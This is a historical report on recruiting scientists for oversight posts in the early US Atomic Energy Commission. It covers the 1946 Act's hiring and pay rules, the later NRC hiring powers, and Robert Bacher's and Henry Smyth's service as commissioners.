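# Recruiting scientists for oversight roles in the early Atomic Energy Commission

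## What the Commission was and which of its jobs were oversight

The United States Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program from January 1947 until Congress disbanded it in the mid-1970s. It took over from the Manhattan Project, the secret Army program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. "The Commission" could mean either the agency or the five full-time commissioners who headed it. The agency built weapons and reactors, and it also decided whether nuclear work was safe enough to go ahead.

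Scientists had joined the Manhattan Project to make something. From 1947 the Commission wanted scientists, often the same ones, to direct, advise on or check what other people made. How strongly these posts attracted scientists, compared with building, depends a good deal on the post. Several of the best-known posts had little to do with safety.

### The fight over civilian control, 1945–46

The War Department began planning for the peacetime management of atomic energy in 1944, according to *Controlling the Atom*, the official history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). In 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy, reviewed a draft law by General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, with two Manhattan Project lawyers present. Congress took up the resulting bill in October 1945. The May-Johnson bill, named for its sponsors, Representative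 Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, would have given a commission of soldiers and civilians control over every form of atomic energy. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules would have risked ten years in prison and a fine. The fine was $100,000 according to the Department of Energy's short history *The Manhattan Project*, but $10,000 according to *December 1945*, an account for the American Physical Society (Garisto, 2021).

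Most of the wartime program's senior men supported the bill. General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, testified for it, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the project's chief civilian administrators. The physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and (with some misgivings) J. Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Many of the scientists below them opposed it. At the project's Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, they complained that the Army would keep control of nuclear research and that the secrecy they had accepted in wartime would now damage their science. The Chicago group enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi, as the Nuclear Museum recounts. The argument was fiercest at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the bombs, because many people there were loyal to Oppenheimer, its wartime director. Even so, by the end of October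 scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Protests flooded the House Military Affairs Committee, as TIME reported in *The Atomic Age*, and its members began to overhaul the bill.

President Truman dropped his support before the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute that put civilians in charge. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, after months of hearings and amendments. The scientists had won civilian control but only some of what they wanted on secrecy. McMahon's first version had encouraged the spread of scientific information, but a spying incident in February 1946 led to changes in the secrecy provisions. The final law created a legal category of secret atomic information, "restricted data", and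 required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the Commission or its contractors.

Groves had opposed McMahon's bill too, and one of his objections was to its requirement that commissioners serve full-time. According to *The Manhattan Project*, he thought the government could recruit more eminent people if the work was part-time. Congress kept the full-time rule for commissioners but also provided for a part-time committee of scientific advisers. The appointments that followed are therefore a rough test of his view, rough because the two posts differed in much besides their hours.

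The scientists' campaign shows that many of them cared who oversaw the atom, but not that they were eager to do it themselves. Recruitment means going to work in an institution, not just lobbying for it. Conant, Fermi and Oppenheimer, who had all backed or accepted the May-Johnson bill, joined the first advisory committee. Two physicists who had worked against military control, Leo Szilard of Chicago and Willy Higinbotham of Los Alamos, were not on that committee or among the first commissioners. The President made these appointments, so their absence is no evidence that they would have refused.

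### What Congress set up

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five commissioners in charge of the agency, to be appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The first commissioners' terms ran only to August 1948, and later commissioners would serve staggered five-year terms. None could hold any other job. Robert Bacher, a physicist who had returned to Cornell University after working at Los Alamos, was the only scientist among the first five. David Lilienthal, the chairman, had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power and development agency. The others were Sumner Pike, a businessman who had served on the Securities and Exchange Commission; Lewis Strauss, an investment banker; and William Waymack, a newspaper editor.

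The five commissioners decided not to divide the work by specialty. Mazuzan and Walker write that Lilienthal and Pike had seen the pitfalls of that arrangement in their earlier agencies and wanted every commissioner informed on every policy matter. This made a physicist's job less scientific, because he cast one of five votes on budgets, labor contracts and security rules as well as on reactors.

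A general manager ran daily operations under the commissioners. Congress also required four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application. The Commission soon added two more, for raw materials and for biology and medicine. The commissioners decided that the four original divisions should plan and evaluate work instead of running it. Much of the authority to negotiate contracts and make appointments went to managers in field offices near the plants.

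The part-time advisers were the nine civilians of the General Advisory Committee (GAC). The President appointed them to advise on scientific and technical matters relating to "materials, production, and research and development". That list doesn't include safety, and Congress wanted the committee mainly to help the Commission do its production work well.

Two other bodies watched the Commission from outside. The Military Liaison Committee represented the armed services. If its members thought the Commission was harming military interests, they could take the dispute to the Secretary of War or the Navy, and a secretary who agreed could take it to the President. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy consisted of nine senators and nine representatives, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1947 the Liaison Committee's members were officers and the Joint Committee's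 were legislators, so the two committees matter to the recruiting of scientists chiefly because they could make life harder or easier for the people the Commission recruited.

### From owner to licensor

In 1947 there was almost no private nuclear industry to regulate. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission owned all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. It also owned every plant that could make this material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

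The Commission owned the plants, but other people ran them. It kept the Manhattan Project's system of contractors, the companies and universities that operated laboratories and factories on the government's behalf. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. Mazuzan and Walker think that the commissioners had no workable alternative, since hiring all those scientists and engineers directly would have meant great delay and disruption. The employment tables of Hewlett and Duncan (1972), in *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history for these years, give an idea of the scale. In December 1947 the Commission had 4,718 civilian employees, only 587 of them in Washington, while its contractors had 50,231. In 1952 the figures were 6,703 and 135,967. So there were about eleven contractor workers for each government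 employee at the start and about twenty five years later. (The contractor figures include construction crews, which were very large by 1952, so one should not read them as a count of scientists.)

This arrangement affected recruiting from the beginning. A physicist could design weapons for the Commission while working for a university, as he might have done anyway, but a commissioner had to give up his position and join the government under hiring and pay rules that Congress had written for the purpose.

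It also determined how the Commission enforced safety. The Commission acted as an owner toward its contractors. Each production contract had to bind the operator to obey the Commission's safety and security regulations and accept frequent inspection by Commission employees. The Commission had a few powers over outsiders that look more like modern regulation. It could license transfers of uranium and thorium ore and refuse fissionable material to anyone not equipped to handle it safely. The Army had already begun distributing radioactive isotopes in the summer of 1946, but only to institutions that could take the necessary precautions, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947).

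In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened the technology to commercial enterprise and allowed private companies to own reactors if the Commission licensed them. The Commission's safety reviewers then had to deal with applicants it neither owned nor paid, and it needed full-time employees to examine applications, issue licenses and inspect the results. The Commission later separated these employees, the regulatory staff, from the people running its own operations. It also kept its other duties. Mazuzan and Walker name regulation as one of its three major statutory functions, alongside developing and testing weapons and encouraging industry to expand the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

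### Directing, advising and reviewing

In this report, an oversight role is one whose holder directs, advises on or reviews nuclear work that other people do. A building role is one whose holder designs, makes or runs weapons, reactors or production plants, or manages those who do. By these definitions, the general manager, the division directors and the field managers mostly held building roles, because they supervised contractors in order to get things made. Some posts are hard to classify and require judgment.

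The commissioners set policy and answered for the whole program, including the bombs. A commissioner who voted for a new plutonium reactor was overseeing the program as a company's board oversees the company. He could not be an independent check on the program, because he helped direct it.

Members of the General Advisory Committee (GAC) could tell the Commission that a weapon design was poor or that a laboratory needed a better leader, and the Commission was free to reject their advice. In 1949 they opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to proceed.

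Reviewers were scientists and engineers who judged whether a particular reactor was safe enough to build or run. The Commission set up a part-time review panel, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, in 1947. It replaced the panel in 1953 with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress wrote into law in 1957. The regulatory staff began doing the same work full-time after the 1954 Act. Health physicists, who measure radiation and protect people from it, did similar work inside the laboratories and plants.

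Only reviewing is regulation in today's sense. Even the reviewers had little independence at first, because the Commission owned the reactors they reviewed before 1954, so they and the builders answered to the same five commissioners. The difference between advising and reviewing still matters for interpreting the appointment lists. Oppenheimer's chairmanship of the GAC is good evidence that a leading physicist would advise a weapons program, but almost no evidence that he, or anyone like him, would have wanted to inspect reactors.

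### Judging how strongly a post drew people

The first GAC had famous members. Besides Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant, it included the physicists I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Their membership is only weak evidence that scientists in 1947 found oversight highly attractive, because the roster lists only those who accepted. It doesn't show how many others declined, what members sacrificed to serve, or whether they joined for the work itself, out of duty, for the influence, or because a friend asked. Their eminence also partly reflects the President's search for eminent people.

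Four pieces of information help more, where the records contain them. The first is who was asked and refused, which published records rarely show. Before choosing a general manager, the Commission had an outside panel suggest several names, but the Commission's report to Congress named only the man it recommended, Carroll Wilson. The report doesn't show whether he was the first choice. Refusals tend to appear in letters, diaries and later interviews, if they appear at all.

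Serving on the GAC took much less time than serving as a commissioner. The GAC had to meet at least four times a year, and in January 1947 its members planned to meet every two months. The first meeting lasted two days. At that rate, a member would have spent about twelve days a year in meetings, plus time for reading and subcommittee work, while keeping his university chair or company job. A commissioner gave up his job, so a scientist's decision to become one is much better evidence about his motivation than a decision to join the GAC.

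We can also compare how long people stayed with how long they had agreed to stay. Fermi left the GAC when his term expired on 1 August 1950, so he served as long as he had agreed to and no longer. The dates are harder to interpret for posts with no fixed term. Hewlett and Duncan list James Fisk as the first director of research, from February 1947 to August 1948. Four months passed before Kenneth Pitzer succeeded him, and after Pitzer left in June 1951, more than five months passed before the next director arrived. Several people may have turned the job down, but slow security investigations or a fussy search would leave the same gap.

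The last is what people left for. A physicist who resigned to go back to research may have disliked the post, or he may always have preferred physics. Strauss, who was not a scientist, left the Commission in 1950 to work in finance and came back three years later as its chairman, so leaving did not necessarily mean a lasting loss of interest.

None of this means much without the same information about building jobs. The wartime project is a misleading standard for those jobs because people joined it during a war. After the war, Groves tried to "hold the line", as the Department of Energy puts it, by keeping the plants and their staff in good order until a civilian commission could take over. He only partly succeeded. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the program lost manpower and momentum because of the year and a half of delay, so it was hard to keep people in building jobs too. A scientist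 considering an oversight post in 1947 should be compared with a colleague deciding that year whether to stay at Los Alamos.

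## The hiring and pay rules Congress wrote in 1946

A scientist at Los Alamos drew his salary from the University of California. One who joined the Commission became a federal employee, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 limited what the Commission could offer him. The Act set the salaries for the most senior posts, and section 12(a)(4) covered everyone else on the Commission's own staff.

### Section 12(a)(4), clause by clause

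The 1946 Act's paragraph on hiring and pay begins by giving the Commission a general power to appoint the officers and employees it needed and to set their pay. This power covered the Commission's own staff, whether they managed plutonium production or checked safety precautions. It did not cover contractors' workers, because the Commission did not employ them.

As a general rule, Congress required the Commission to appoint its staff under the civil-service laws and pay them under the Classification Act of 1923, which fixed the grades and salaries of federal jobs. An agency that followed these laws filled most posts by open competition and paid what the grade allowed.

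Congress then added a generous exception. "To the extent the Commission deems such action necessary", it could hire people and set their pay "without regard to such laws". The commissioners could decide this without the consent of the Civil Service Commission, the separate agency that oversaw federal hiring. Congress set no maximum salary in this clause and did not restrict the exception to scientists. But the commissioners had to think the departure necessary for their work, so in principle they needed a reason to hire anyone outside the normal rules, whether a typist or a physicist.

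The last sentence of the paragraph required the Commission to make "adequate provision for administrative review" of any decision to dismiss any employee. "Any employee" included people hired under the exception, who might otherwise have had little protection. A professor thinking of giving up a permanent chair could take some comfort from this, though perhaps not much, because Congress let the Commission decide who would review dismissals and how. The requirement did not cover applicants whom the Commission turned down.

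The 1946 Act made civil-service appointment the default but let the Commission depart from it for staff of every kind. An archived Wikipedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, repeats the common claim that the staff were outside the civil service, and says this was meant to give the agency exceptional freedom in hiring scientists and engineers. That claim is wrong about the 1946 Act but closer to the truth from 1949, when the Commission's jobs left the competitive system for good.

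Congress set stricter pay limits for its own experts than for the Commission's. Under section 15(e), the Joint Committee could appoint whatever specialists and consultants it thought necessary, but it could not pay them more than the Classification Act prescribed for comparable duties. If both bodies wanted the same reactor engineer, the Commission could outbid the committee meant to supervise it by offering a salary above the federal scale.

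### What the senior posts paid

Section 12(a)(4) let the Commission ignore the Classification Act for a staff physicist, but it did not apply to posts whose salaries Congress had fixed elsewhere in the Act. The Commission could not pay its director of research more than the statutory rate, for example. *An Act To amend the Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1950) revised some of these rates.

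| Post | Kind of role | Pay under the 1946 Act | Pay under the 1950 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Oversight (directing) | $17,500 a year | $20,000 a year |
| Other commissioners | Oversight (directing) | $15,000 a year | $18,000 a year |
| General manager | Mostly building | $15,000 a year | Up to $20,000 a year |
| Division directors | Mostly building | $14,000 a year | No change in this law |
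| GAC members | Oversight (advising) | $50 a day, plus expenses | No change in this law |

Copies of the 1946 Act disagree about the general manager's salary. One transcription gives $15,000, but the machine-read text of a scanned copy, U.S. Congress's *An Act For the development and control of atomic energy*, gives $16,000. The machine-read text also gives $16,000 for the ordinary commissioners, which is almost certainly a misreading, because the U.S. Congress (1948) restated their pay as $15,000 when it amended the Act. The software had trouble with fives elsewhere in the document too. The $16,000 for the general manager is very probably the same mistake.

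At the 1946 rates, a scientist had little financial reason to prefer running the program to overseeing it, or the reverse. A commissioner earned the same as the general manager and $1,000 more than the director of research. The 1950 amendment allowed the general manager to earn as much as the chairman and $2,000 more than the other four commissioners, who were his superiors. It also let the commissioners choose and dismiss him, where previously the President had appointed him. Congress seems to have decided that the general manager's salary was the one that needed room for bargaining. In 1957 it raised his ceiling again, to $22,000.

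Members of the General Advisory Committee earned much less than these salaries. They received $50 for each day they spent in meetings or conferences. In 1947 the full committee met eight times for a total of 20 days, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948). That was about eight more days than the members' original plan had implied, and a member who attended every meeting would have earned $1,000. Subcommittee meetings and special surveys took additional time, so thirty days a year is a reasonable estimate for a busy member, who would have earned $1,500, a tenth of an ordinary commissioner's salary.

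Commissioners and GAC members, however, earned nearly the same amount per day. A commissioner who worked 250 days a year earned $60 a day but had no other salary, while a GAC member kept his regular one. In section 12(c), Congress made part-time advising easier still by exempting advisers from some of the conflict-of-interest laws.

Under the Act, Congress paid its commissioners about what it paid the managers under them. The $15,000 salary might have been a raise for one physicist and a cut for another, depending on what each had been earning. Judging whether Congress underpaid the commissioners would require the salaries of senior professors and industrial research directors from the same years, as well as the top of the civil-service scale. The later raises don't settle the matter either, since they may have done little more than keep up with postwar prices.

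### How the Commission built its own staff

Most of the Commission's first employees were transferred from the Manhattan Project. An executive order that Truman signed on 31 December 1946 moved all the project's civilian officers and employees to the new agency, except any the Commission and the Secretary of War agreed to leave out. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Congress* (1947) includes the order. The commissioners told the transferred staff to keep doing their jobs as they had for the Army. This was sensible because the plants were running, but it means the size of the early staff doesn't show how well the Commission recruited.

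To fill senior posts, the commissioners relied heavily on the opinions of eminent people. A subcommittee of the GAC recommended James Fisk as director of research. Fisk had been assistant director of physical research at the Bell Telephone Laboratories and had just become a professor at Harvard. The GAC also proposed a five-man panel to help find a director of engineering, and the Commission assembled another panel, mostly of accountants, to advise on a comptroller.

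These searches relied little on section 12(a)(4). Congress had separately told the Commission to appoint the division directors and had set their pay, so the Commission did not need that section's exception to hire Fisk. Still, the searches show that the commissioners thought good recruiting meant asking people who knew the field whom to approach, which is not how open competition works. By February 1948 the Commission reported that experienced people held all the directorships and field managers' posts and most of the other principal jobs, so the statutory salaries had not kept the posts empty.

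The Commission was less sure of its position on lower-level staff. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) describes an effort to attract and keep first-rate administrators, scientists and engineers. The Commission was studying whether its salaries were adequate, along with housing, retirement and professional working conditions. The report's account of personnel gives no salary scale, so members of Congress could not have judged from it whether, or how far, the Commission was departing from the Classification Act.

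The Commission also set up a Scientific Personnel Committee, chaired by the physicist F. W. Loomis of the University of Illinois. Its members included the business manager of the University of Chicago and managers from Standard Oil of Indiana's laboratories and the Mellon Institute. These institutions hired many scientists, so the members presumably knew what good chemists were paid. The committee was to advise on personnel management in the Commission's research facilities. Its advice might have helped a health physicist in one of the laboratories, but its remit did not cover reviewers in Washington.

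For its first two years, the Commission used a series of temporary personnel arrangements. These ended on 9 January 1949, when its jobs permanently left the competitive civil service and came under an independent merit system, as Physics Today's *AEC News* (1949) reported. The new system kept the existing pay scales and provided the same leave and retirement benefits that other federal employees had.

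The Commission made fairly modest use of this large power. It gave up competitive hiring but copied much of the rest of the federal package, which suggests that it cared more about choosing its own people than about outbidding other agencies for them. But the notice has no figures, and the "present pay scales" it mentions may already have been higher than the Classification Act's.

Matching the federal benefits also meant that a scientist at another government laboratory would not have had to accept worse leave or a worse pension to join the Commission. This probably mattered less to a university scientist, who had to decide whether he wanted to enter government service at all.

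### Contractor payrolls

Section 12(a)(4) governed the pay of only about one in ten people in the program. At the end of May 1947 the Commission had 4,133 employees, about half of them at Oak Ridge and fewer than 200 in Washington. Total employment, including contractors' workers, was 41,513. More than 900 officers and enlisted men, on loan from the armed services, also worked for the Commission. The scientists who designed weapons and reactors mostly worked for contractors, to whom the federal salary scale did not apply.

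Contractors were not completely free to set pay, because the Commission reviewed wage rates at the plants and laboratories that private firms ran on a cost-reimbursement basis. But the Commission could offer terms through a contract that it could not offer through a federal appointment. By mid-1947 it had begun to commit itself, in certain research contracts, to three years' salary for key scientists. It expected this to help contractors "attract and hold top-caliber scientists".

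When Truman named Robert Bacher a commissioner in October 1946, Bacher faced a term of only about twenty-one months. A leading scientist at a contractor's laboratory might have had a more securely funded salary than the commissioner responsible for the contract.

So the exception in section 12(a)(4) was hardly needed for building jobs, because the government could already get around its own salary scale by paying a university or a company to do the hiring. The exception was more useful for work that the Commission had to do with its own employees, such as managing contractors, inspecting their compliance with safety rules, and, after 1954, examining the plans of private reactor owners. Having to change employers to do full-time oversight probably discouraged more people than a pay difference of one or two thousand dollars did, though this is an inference from the rules.

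The Commission could avoid the problem by asking for less of a scientist's time. Other parts of section 12(a) allowed it to establish advisory boards, borrow staff from other government agencies with their consent, and use "voluntary or uncompensated personnel". In 1947 more than 100 leading scientists were helping it decide which technical papers it could safely make public, at a rate of about 100 articles a month. Hardly any of them would have had to change jobs to do this reviewing, though its purpose was to protect secrets rather than to guard against radiation.

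The Commission also faced shortages that no pay rule could fix quickly. It reported "a severe shortage of physicians and biophysicists competent in the nuclear field", whom it needed to protect workers against radiation. A higher salary might have drawn a biophysicist from one laboratory to another, but it would not have increased the number of biophysicists in the country. The law also required an FBI investigation of every employee, which the Commission could not avoid by offering higher pay.

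Housing was another difficulty. Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Richland, the town that served Hanford, were isolated towns the government had built during the war, and the Commission owned the houses. Most of those at Oak Ridge were temporary. The commissioners told Congress that they could not attract and hold able men for the plants and laboratories unless living conditions were comparable to those in normal communities. Section 12(a)(5) let them build houses and provide health and recreation services at the sites. The Commission spent the money for housing and services mainly at the places where people built things.

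### The clause since 1954

Congress carried the hiring clause over into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and it is still law, as section 2201(d) of the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*. In much the same words as before, the clause applies civil-service law by default, allows an exception, and provides for review of dismissals, but it now refers to newer pay statutes instead of the Classification Act.

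Under a limit Congress added later, staff hired outside the civil-service rules may not earn more than the federal scale would give them for a job of equal difficulty or responsibility. The limit does not apply to posts whose pay Congress has fixed by law. There is also an exception for scientific and technical staff, who may earn up to the highest rate of grade 18, formerly the top of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. The original 1946 clause had neither the limit nor any special treatment for scientists.

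In 1974 Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take over the old Commission's regulatory work. Congress left in place the power to hire without regard to the civil-service laws, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization. The NRC doesn't build weapons or reactors, so that power now helps to staff an agency devoted to oversight. Most NRC posts are in the "excepted service", the category of federal jobs exempt from competitive hiring.

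The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, gave the agency further powers. It deals mainly with licensing new reactors and fuels, but section 502 of U.S. Congress's *118th Congress Public Law 67* covers the workforce, and NRC's *About the ADVANCE Act* lists support for recruiting and keeping staff among the law's effects. Under the provision headed *Direct hire authority*, the NRC's chairman may appoint "exceptionally well-qualified individuals" directly to certain posts. The pay clause of *Commission workforce* also allows the chairman to set their pay without regard to the General Schedule, except for members of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career federal managers. The law firm Van Ness Feldman gives the limits as 120 people in the excepted service and 20 in term-limited positions each fiscal year.

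The NRC could already hire outside the competitive system, and it probably needed a second power to do so partly because of pay. Section 2201(d) ties most NRC salaries to the General Schedule, and the 2024 law loosens that tie for a limited number of people. The Federation of American Scientists also reads the new law as directing the NRC to make fuller use of the flexibility it already had, and urges the agency not to hesitate.

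A hiring freeze can prevent an agency from using its hiring powers. During a later freeze on federal hiring, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell asked whether appointments necessary under the ADVANCE Act would be exempt. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff* reports that Brooke Poole Clark, the general counsel, did not believe the freeze would limit the use of the new powers, provided the agency first sought an exception on public-safety grounds.

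## Physicists who became full-time commissioners, 1946 to 1961

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not require any of the five commissioners to be a scientist, and for part of that autumn it looked as if none of them would be. The commissioners had an oversight role, but they were also responsible for getting bombs made, and a physicist who took the job had to give up running his laboratory.

### Choosing the first five

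President Truman named the commissioners at a news conference on 28 October 1946. According to the transcript from the Truman Library (1946), he said they would start work immediately, on interim appointments, and go before the Senate when it next met. Asked about their party affiliations, he said he hadn't inquired. Time's *Out of Turn* counted one New Dealer and three Republicans among them and concluded that politics had apparently played no part. The magazine also reported that colleagues of Robert Bacher, then 41, regarded him as one of the country's half-dozen leading nuclear physicists.

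Bacher told the story of his recruitment several times, most fully to Mary Terrall in *Robert F. Bacher*, an oral history that Caltech recorded in 1981 and 1983. Clark Clifford, one of Truman's assistants, was assembling the Commission. By the time anyone approached Bacher, David Lilienthal had agreed to be chairman and the three other non-scientists had also accepted.

Bacher gave two explanations of why there was still no scientist. He told Terrall that the original idea had been to do without one, which he thought made some sense because running the Commission involved national policy at least as much as technical policy. But he told Finn Aaserud in *Robert Bacher*, a 1986 interview for the American Institute of Physics, that the recruiters had been advised to get a scientist and had failed. They had tried several very senior people who had helped direct the war effort from Washington,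 but none would stay there any longer. Both explanations could be true if the White House changed its mind, or if it gave up on having a scientist after the refusals.

The second explanation is more interesting here because it involves eminent scientists turning down full-time oversight. Bacher gave no names, and his description would fit Vannevar Bush, James Conant, or others. He had also pieced the story together afterwards and was recalling it forty years later. If he was right, his account supports General Groves's view that full-time posts would put off eminent people. It doesn't show that these men disliked oversight in particular, because people tired of wartime Washington might just as readily have refused to manage a weapons program from there.

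### What Bacher gave up

Bacher had returned to Cornell from Los Alamos in January 1946, and from February he and the theorist Hans Bethe were planning a new laboratory for high-energy physics. They intended to build a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, that would bring electrons to 300 million electron volts. No synchrotron then under construction was designed to reach an energy that high. Bacher was to be the laboratory's first director. When Lee DuBridge, the new president of Caltech, tried to hire him that autumn, Bacher said he couldn't think of leaving Cornell for another university.

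Bacher was in New York when Lilienthal telephoned. He had spent much of the late summer there helping the American delegation to the United Nations work out whether international control of atomic energy was technically feasible. He told Lilienthal that he was extremely doubtful about joining the Commission but agreed to talk, and Lilienthal sent a government plane for him. In Washington, Bacher heard that if he refused, the Commission would have no scientist.

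Bacher remembered this as pressure, and he was never sure that what the recruiters told him was true. He said so to both Aaserud and the historian Martin Sherwin, whose 1983 interview with him is published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Robert Bacher’s Interview*. Hewlett and Duncan write that he accepted only because he was convinced there would otherwise be no scientist, but that conviction must have come from the recruiters. They may have been bluffing, but the argument was well suited to Bacher, who already held strong views about where scientists belonged in government. He told Aaserud that he had seen agencies go wrong by keeping their technical people three or four levels below those who made policy.

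He had little time to decide. He told Terrall that the call came toward the end of October, which would have left him a few days at most before Truman's announcement. He told Aaserud that it came in September or early October, which would have given him longer but may be less accurate. He was allowed to consult only a handful of people, among them his wife, Bethe and the president of Cornell. He asked Truman not to pressure the university for his sake, because he thought that would be unfair.

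Commissioners could hold no other job, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial report of Atomic Energy Commission* (1947) mentions that the members needed time to sever their ties before starting. Bacher still remained a Cornell professor, on leave, but he gave up his directorship there. He told the university to find someone else, and it chose Robert Wilson, who had led a group in Bacher's division at Los Alamos.

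Bacher could return to his professorship, but someone else would be running the laboratory he had planned. He thought it would invite trouble to go back as a member of a laboratory that he had started and someone else now ran well. A scientist with no new laboratory to build would have given up less by joining the Commission.

The move to Washington was also hard on Bacher's family. Housing was scarce, and his wife and their two children, aged ten and eight, didn't join him until after Christmas. Bacher thought the move was bad for the children's education.

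### The confirmation hearings

Because the appointments were interim, Bacher gave up the directorship before the Senate had voted on him. The hearings ran from 27 January to 4 March 1947, in the first weeks after the Commission took over the program. Hewlett and Duncan list dates for 25 days of testimony.

Lilienthal faced most of the hostility. Kenneth McKellar, an elderly senator from Tennessee, had quarreled with him over patronage at the Tennessee Valley Authority and was determined to show that he had led a Communist cell there. He asked where Lilienthal's parents had been born and whether his sympathies were "very leftist". By 4 February, Hewlett and Duncan write, Lilienthal was exhausted and close to panic, and he had to lie down several times in his office that morning. In the afternoon he answered McKellar with an impromptu speech on democracy and civil liberties that won over much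 of the press. The Senate confirmed him in April by 50 to 31.

Bacher had an easier time. He assured the committee that he appreciated the need for close liaison with the armed services, and said he had not joined the scientists who protested against the Vandenberg amendment, which created the Military Liaison Committee. Anyone prominent in the scientists' campaign for civilian control would have found that assurance harder to give.

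The confirmation hearings mostly took up Bacher's time. The commissioners believed they should all attend whenever they were in Washington, and he told Terrall that this became a real impediment to their work. In retrospect, he thought they had probably been wrong to go. A scientist reading the newspapers that winter would have learned that a commissioner might have to defend his loyalty in public before he had done much in the job. It is unknown whether this put off any particular candidate.

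### What a physicist did on the Commission

Bacher's first tasks had more to do with production than with oversight. In early November the commissioners toured the program's sites. At Los Alamos they found that the laboratory had almost lost the ability to make one critical part of the bomb, and that nobody had produced a good one for several months. At Hanford the plutonium reactors were running at much reduced power. Bacher thought the government was nevertheless conducting its foreign policy as if it had a large stock of bombs.

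One of Bacher's jobs was plainly a check on other people's work. When the Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947, it sent him to Los Alamos to make an inventory of the fissionable material. He and about half a dozen others spent two days in the storage vaults. Bacher would point to a container, someone would find the card describing its contents, and they would open the container and look. He used a particle counter to distinguish enriched uranium from ordinary uranium. To test plutonium, he compared its weight with that of a similar piece of uranium and felt for the heat that large pieces of plutonium give off. Everyone in the group then signed the result, including the colonel in charge and the laboratory's director. Bacher believed that no one had physically checked the stock before.

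It is hard to imagine Strauss or Waymack doing this. A commissioner without Bacher's training could have ordered an inventory, but he would have had to rely on the laboratory's own staff to tell him whether the metal matched the description on its card.

Being a physicist also gave Bacher influence over the budget. The budget staff had left scientific work out of the first budget because they thought they couldn't defend it very well. Bacher offered to defend it himself. He told the congressional committee that the Act directed the Commission to support research, and the exchange took fifteen or twenty minutes. The Commission got the money and passed several million dollars a year to the Office of Naval Research, which already had a system for supporting university physics.

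Bacher spent much of the summer of 1947 at Los Alamos, because he thought information became distorted as it passed up through layers of management. There he learned that the laboratory knew more about one area of weapon design than he had supposed, enough to increase the number of bombs the country could make from its existing material. He cabled his colleagues, and the order to go ahead came back almost at once. In the spring of 1948 he went to the Pacific for three weeks of weapon tests, because the Commission's lawyers had decided that only a commissioner could be given authority to use up fissionable material in an explosion, and the other four expected him to go. Officially, the four-star general in command reported to him, which he found silly.

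During his last year, Bacher worked mainly on a plan for four new reactors, which he announced in February 1949. He also helped choose the members of the first General Advisory Committee. By his own account, though, most of the problems before the Commission weren't technical, and he spent much of his time on questions such as who should receive a security clearance. Outside scientists also approached the Commission through him. In 1947, according to Hewlett and Duncan, Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois, used him to press the Commission to let foreign researchers have radioisotopes.

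Bacher had considerable influence, but he used most of it to get more and better weapons, more research and new reactors. He saw himself as carrying out the President's policy, and stopping plutonium production, for instance, would have gone against Truman's directives. A physicist who wanted to restrain the program would have found a commissioner's powers much less useful.

### Leaving for Caltech

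Bacher had agreed to serve for a little under two years, which matched the end of the first term in August 1948. Truman asked him to accept another term, and he agreed on the understanding that he needn't finish it. He left in May 1949. He told an interviewer for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he had stayed about a year longer than he had promised, but it was closer to nine months.

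Bacher left the Commission because he was tired and feared that if he waited he would never get back to a university. He had spent the summer of 1948 at Brookhaven, the Commission's new laboratory on Long Island, partly to catch up with the particle physics he was missing in Washington. DuBridge now repeated his offer of a place at Caltech, either as a professor or as head of physics, mathematics and astronomy. Bacher wanted to do research but took the administrative job, on condition that Caltech expand into high-energy physics. He told Terrall that the choice probably illustrated a major failing in his makeup.

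He had resigned from Cornell before he seriously considered any other post, so he ended up without the laboratory or the chair. His career hardly suffered. He ran the Caltech division until 1962 and then became the institute's first provost, though the loss of his own research was more lasting.

That summer Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the Commission of mismanagement, and the Joint Committee sent a plane to northern Michigan to fetch Bacher from his vacation so he could testify. In September the government called him back to help judge whether the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

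### Smyth and his successors

Before resigning, Bacher talked to Lilienthal about finding another scientist to replace him. Bacher told Terrall that the search was difficult because senior scientists were scarce and reluctant to leave their posts for full-time work. After many discussions with the GAC, particularly J. Robert Oppenheimer, they settled on Henry Smyth of Princeton. Truman agreed that a scientist should follow Bacher.

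Smyth was well known for the Smyth report, the official public account of the bomb project that the Army released in August 1945. At the confirmation hearings in 1947, Lilienthal complained of authorized breaches of security and admitted, when asked, that he meant the report. Two years later he helped recruit Smyth. Hickenlooper's investigation began only a few days after Smyth took office, so Smyth faced criticism of decisions he hadn't made.

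Smyth served for a little over five years, longer than any other physicist of the period. In June 1954 he was the only commissioner to vote for restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, and that September he resigned and went back to Princeton. In his account, Bacher explains why the recruiters wanted Smyth but says much less about why Smyth accepted. Smyth's length of service suggests that he found the work worth doing.

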